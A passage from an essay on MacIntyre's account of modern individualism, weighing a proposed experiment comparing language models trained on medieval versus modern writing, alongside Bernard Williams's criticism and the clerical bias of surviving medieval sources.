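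The evidence that could vindicate or undermine MacIntyre is therefore mainly historical. He says that studies of the family, religion and the labour market already cover part of the history he needs, namely how modern people came to see themselves as individuals. The closest test using language models would compare some trained only on medieval writing with others trained only on modern writing, matched for amount of text and range of topics. If conflicting sources made the modern models flip their answers more often, that would fit his account. Bernard Williams, reviewing *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* in the London Review of Books, complained that MacIntyre exaggerates both the coherence of the past and the incoherence of the present. This experiment could easily make the past look too coherent as well, because most surviving medieval writing is by clerics, who had far more in common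 with each other than with the people they preached to.
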